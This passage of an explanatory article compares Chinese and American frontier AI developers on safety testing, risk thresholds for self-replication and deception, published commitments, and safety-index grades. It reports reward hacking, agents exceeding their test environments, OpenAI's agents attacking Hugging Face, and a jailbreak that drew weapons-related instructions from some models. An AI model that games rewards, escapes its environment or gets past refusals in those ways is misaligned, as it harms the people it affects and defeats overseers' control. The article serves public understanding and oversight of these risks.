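- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

Each area has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable danger. A model below both is in the green zone, and its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer is supposed to suspend its development, release or both.

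In a hypothetical example for self-replication, a developer might draw the yellow line at a model that can copy itself to another computer when a tester has removed the obstacles, and the red line at one that can do so despite working security. With only the red line, the developer would learn of the danger too late to respond gradually.

All of the recent models that the lab evaluated were in the green or yellow zones, and none had crossed a red line. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't cover later models. The lab also follows what it calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability. This is a goal for researchers that nobody enforces, and the lab can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek suspend a model that lands in the red zone.

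Concordia AI's second project, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia uses published tests to give a model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well it behaves. It then gives the model a risk index.

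Concordia scores capability and safety separately because a model that knows less may be more dangerous to release. For example, a model that answers 60 percent of the questions on a virology test correctly and refuses no dangerous requests may pose more risk than one that answers 90 percent correctly but refuses nearly all such requests.

In its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year in every field, by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Weak refusals were part of the problem. On one biology test, only 40 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful requests.

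The differences between companies only partly followed nationality. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four fields. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then safer again in the three misuse fields. Risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology and for Grok, from the American company xAI, in loss of control.

The loss-of-control scores are the hardest to interpret. One of the tests behind them measures honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80 points on it, and 30 percent scored below 50. But a model can lie about something trivial without trying to escape, so a low honesty score is at best an early warning sign. The biology tests have a similar weakness. They measure knowledge and refusals, but a model that answers questions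 about DNA well may still be little help to an amateur in a real laboratory.

Concordia's more recent findings are more worrying. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The platform includes developers from several countries, so the results don't reflect Chinese models alone. If Concordia changed its scoring in the new version, that could explain some of the rise.

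The number of papers on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 26 a month in a year, according to a 2025 Concordia report summarised in ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Researchers had begun to work seriously on detecting deception and on aligning systems more capable than humans. In late 2025, AI Safety in China listed new Chinese papers on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves and on stopping people from retraining a model to do harm. Research on preventing such retraining is especially useful for China because so many of its models are open.

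CAICT found serious weaknesses in Chinese coding models. But most of its published results don't name the model, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital choosing between two Chinese models can't find out which one failed, and the company behind the worse one suffers no embarrassment.

### What the companies promised

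At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries promised to write safety frameworks, which set out in advance how dangerous a model may become before its developer must act. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign at the time. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Seoul that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed early preparation. Two smaller Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris in February 2025.

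In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, published its own set of commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek. ZDNet Korea reports that they promised to set up dedicated safety teams, have red teams attack their models and strengthen data security.

Z.ai does not appear to have kept its Seoul promise. Two years later, it had published no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Z.ai could have an unpublished framework, but outsiders would be unable to check whether it obeys its own thresholds.

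The companies have a better record on the Chinese commitments, partly because these are easier to keep. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. According to Concordia AI, ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether all seventeen companies red-team their models, and how well they do it.

Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't among the Seoul signatories, and neither has published a framework, which isn't unusual. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The French company Mistral, which the index also graded, had none either.

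American companies have published more commitments, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now say that whether they pause depends on what their competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Still, outsiders could detect that retreat only because Anthropic had published its original promise, and DeepSeek has never published a threshold that they could use to judge its conduct.

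### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had results published by the day of release, The Indian Express reports in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted many kinds of tests, including those for privacy and toxic language, so even the results for those 31 may not cover weapons or loss of control.

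The figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. If a company releases ten sizes of one model and tests only the largest, SemiAnalysis counts nine failures. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It includes only published tests, and companies may run others without telling anyone. The report gives no equivalent figure for American developers, so it can't show how much worse the Chinese ones are.

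No major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model together with public tests of its dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models. Concordia's 2025 report found that, of 13 Chinese frontier developers, nine had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results, but none had reported on weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

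This silence is more serious when the models are open. Bengio and colleagues want developers to test what a malicious user could do with an open model by retraining it for harm before release. Fu Ying has argued that outsiders can find problems more easily in open models, but they may find them only when it is too late to recall the model.

In 2025, researchers at the China Media Project reported in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that they had used a simple, well-known trick to get weapons-related instructions from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts when they tried it. DeepSeek itself reported in its technical papers that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The China Media Project's test was informal, however, and models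 have changed since then.

### Accidents with agents

Chinese developers have disclosed some misbehaviour by their agents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, went through the Chinese developers' technical papers. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed their developers' own systems. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that none of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outsider.

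Chinese developers have found the same underlying problem as American ones. Developers train agents by rewarding them with points, and an agent sometimes finds a way to collect points without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and the agent outscored human players by going round in circles and hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing the race. OpenAI thinks reward hacking was one of the main causes of the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking was "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal.

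So Chinese engineers know that their agents could do something similar. If one did, the public might not hear about it. Since 2025 Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but neither China nor the United States requires companies to tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks anyway. The lack of a known Chinese case could mean that Chinese agents are less capable, that their developers are more careful, or that nobody has announced one.

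Z.ai's experience suggests that even a willing company might find disclosure difficult. It published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the flaws were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, which now says that future findings will go through state databases. Colville takes the change as a sign that Chinese companies can disclose only what the government lets them, though there are also good reasons not to advertise software flaws to hackers.

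### Chinese and American companies side by side

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gives the fairest available comparison of Chinese and American companies, because the same seven experts reviewed both. The experts included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table leaves out Mistral, which came last, and two of the six areas.

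| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
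| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

On average, the five American companies scored about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. The gap is widest in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, and all three Chinese companies failed there. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI, and higher than both xAI and Meta on current harms, which is graded largely on safety benchmarks.

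No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and owed their slightly higher grades to their research. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial with volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone do harm. The leading American companies test and publish more than the Chinese ones, but they don't have a convincing plan for existential safety either.

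The reviewers accused the Chinese companies of "complete passivity" for leaving extreme risks to the government. Chinese regulators have no rules on loss of control, so a company that waits for instructions may end up doing nothing. If there were such rules, a Chinese executive could reasonably argue that obeying regulators is more democratic, or at least more accountable, than letting each company set its own limits.

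The index also has limits that probably hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. The institute relied mostly on public information and couldn't check what companies claimed, so a developer that tests carefully but says nothing about it looks much like one that doesn't test. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its questionnaire, though neither did xAI. Some indicators reward companies for reporting to a G7 process or signing a European Union code, which a Chinese company has less reason to do. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. The index left out several important Chinese developers, including Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent.

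Secrecy can't explain the whole gap, however. When anyone can download a model, publishing test results is itself a safety measure, because hospitals, banks and foreign governments have to decide how to protect themselves from the model and can't use results that its developer keeps private.

### Restricting a model

Chinese developers have taken some further steps since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks.

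These are the closest known Chinese parallels to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. They matter because both companies gave up something, if only a little, and a sceptic could fairly ask for such evidence. A staged release is a real precaution if the developer uses the first stage to look for dangerous behaviour and is prepared to stop there, but an ordinary product launch if that stage only gives paying customers early access. Moonshot's curbs also offer more protection on a model the company runs on its own servers than on one people can download and retrain.
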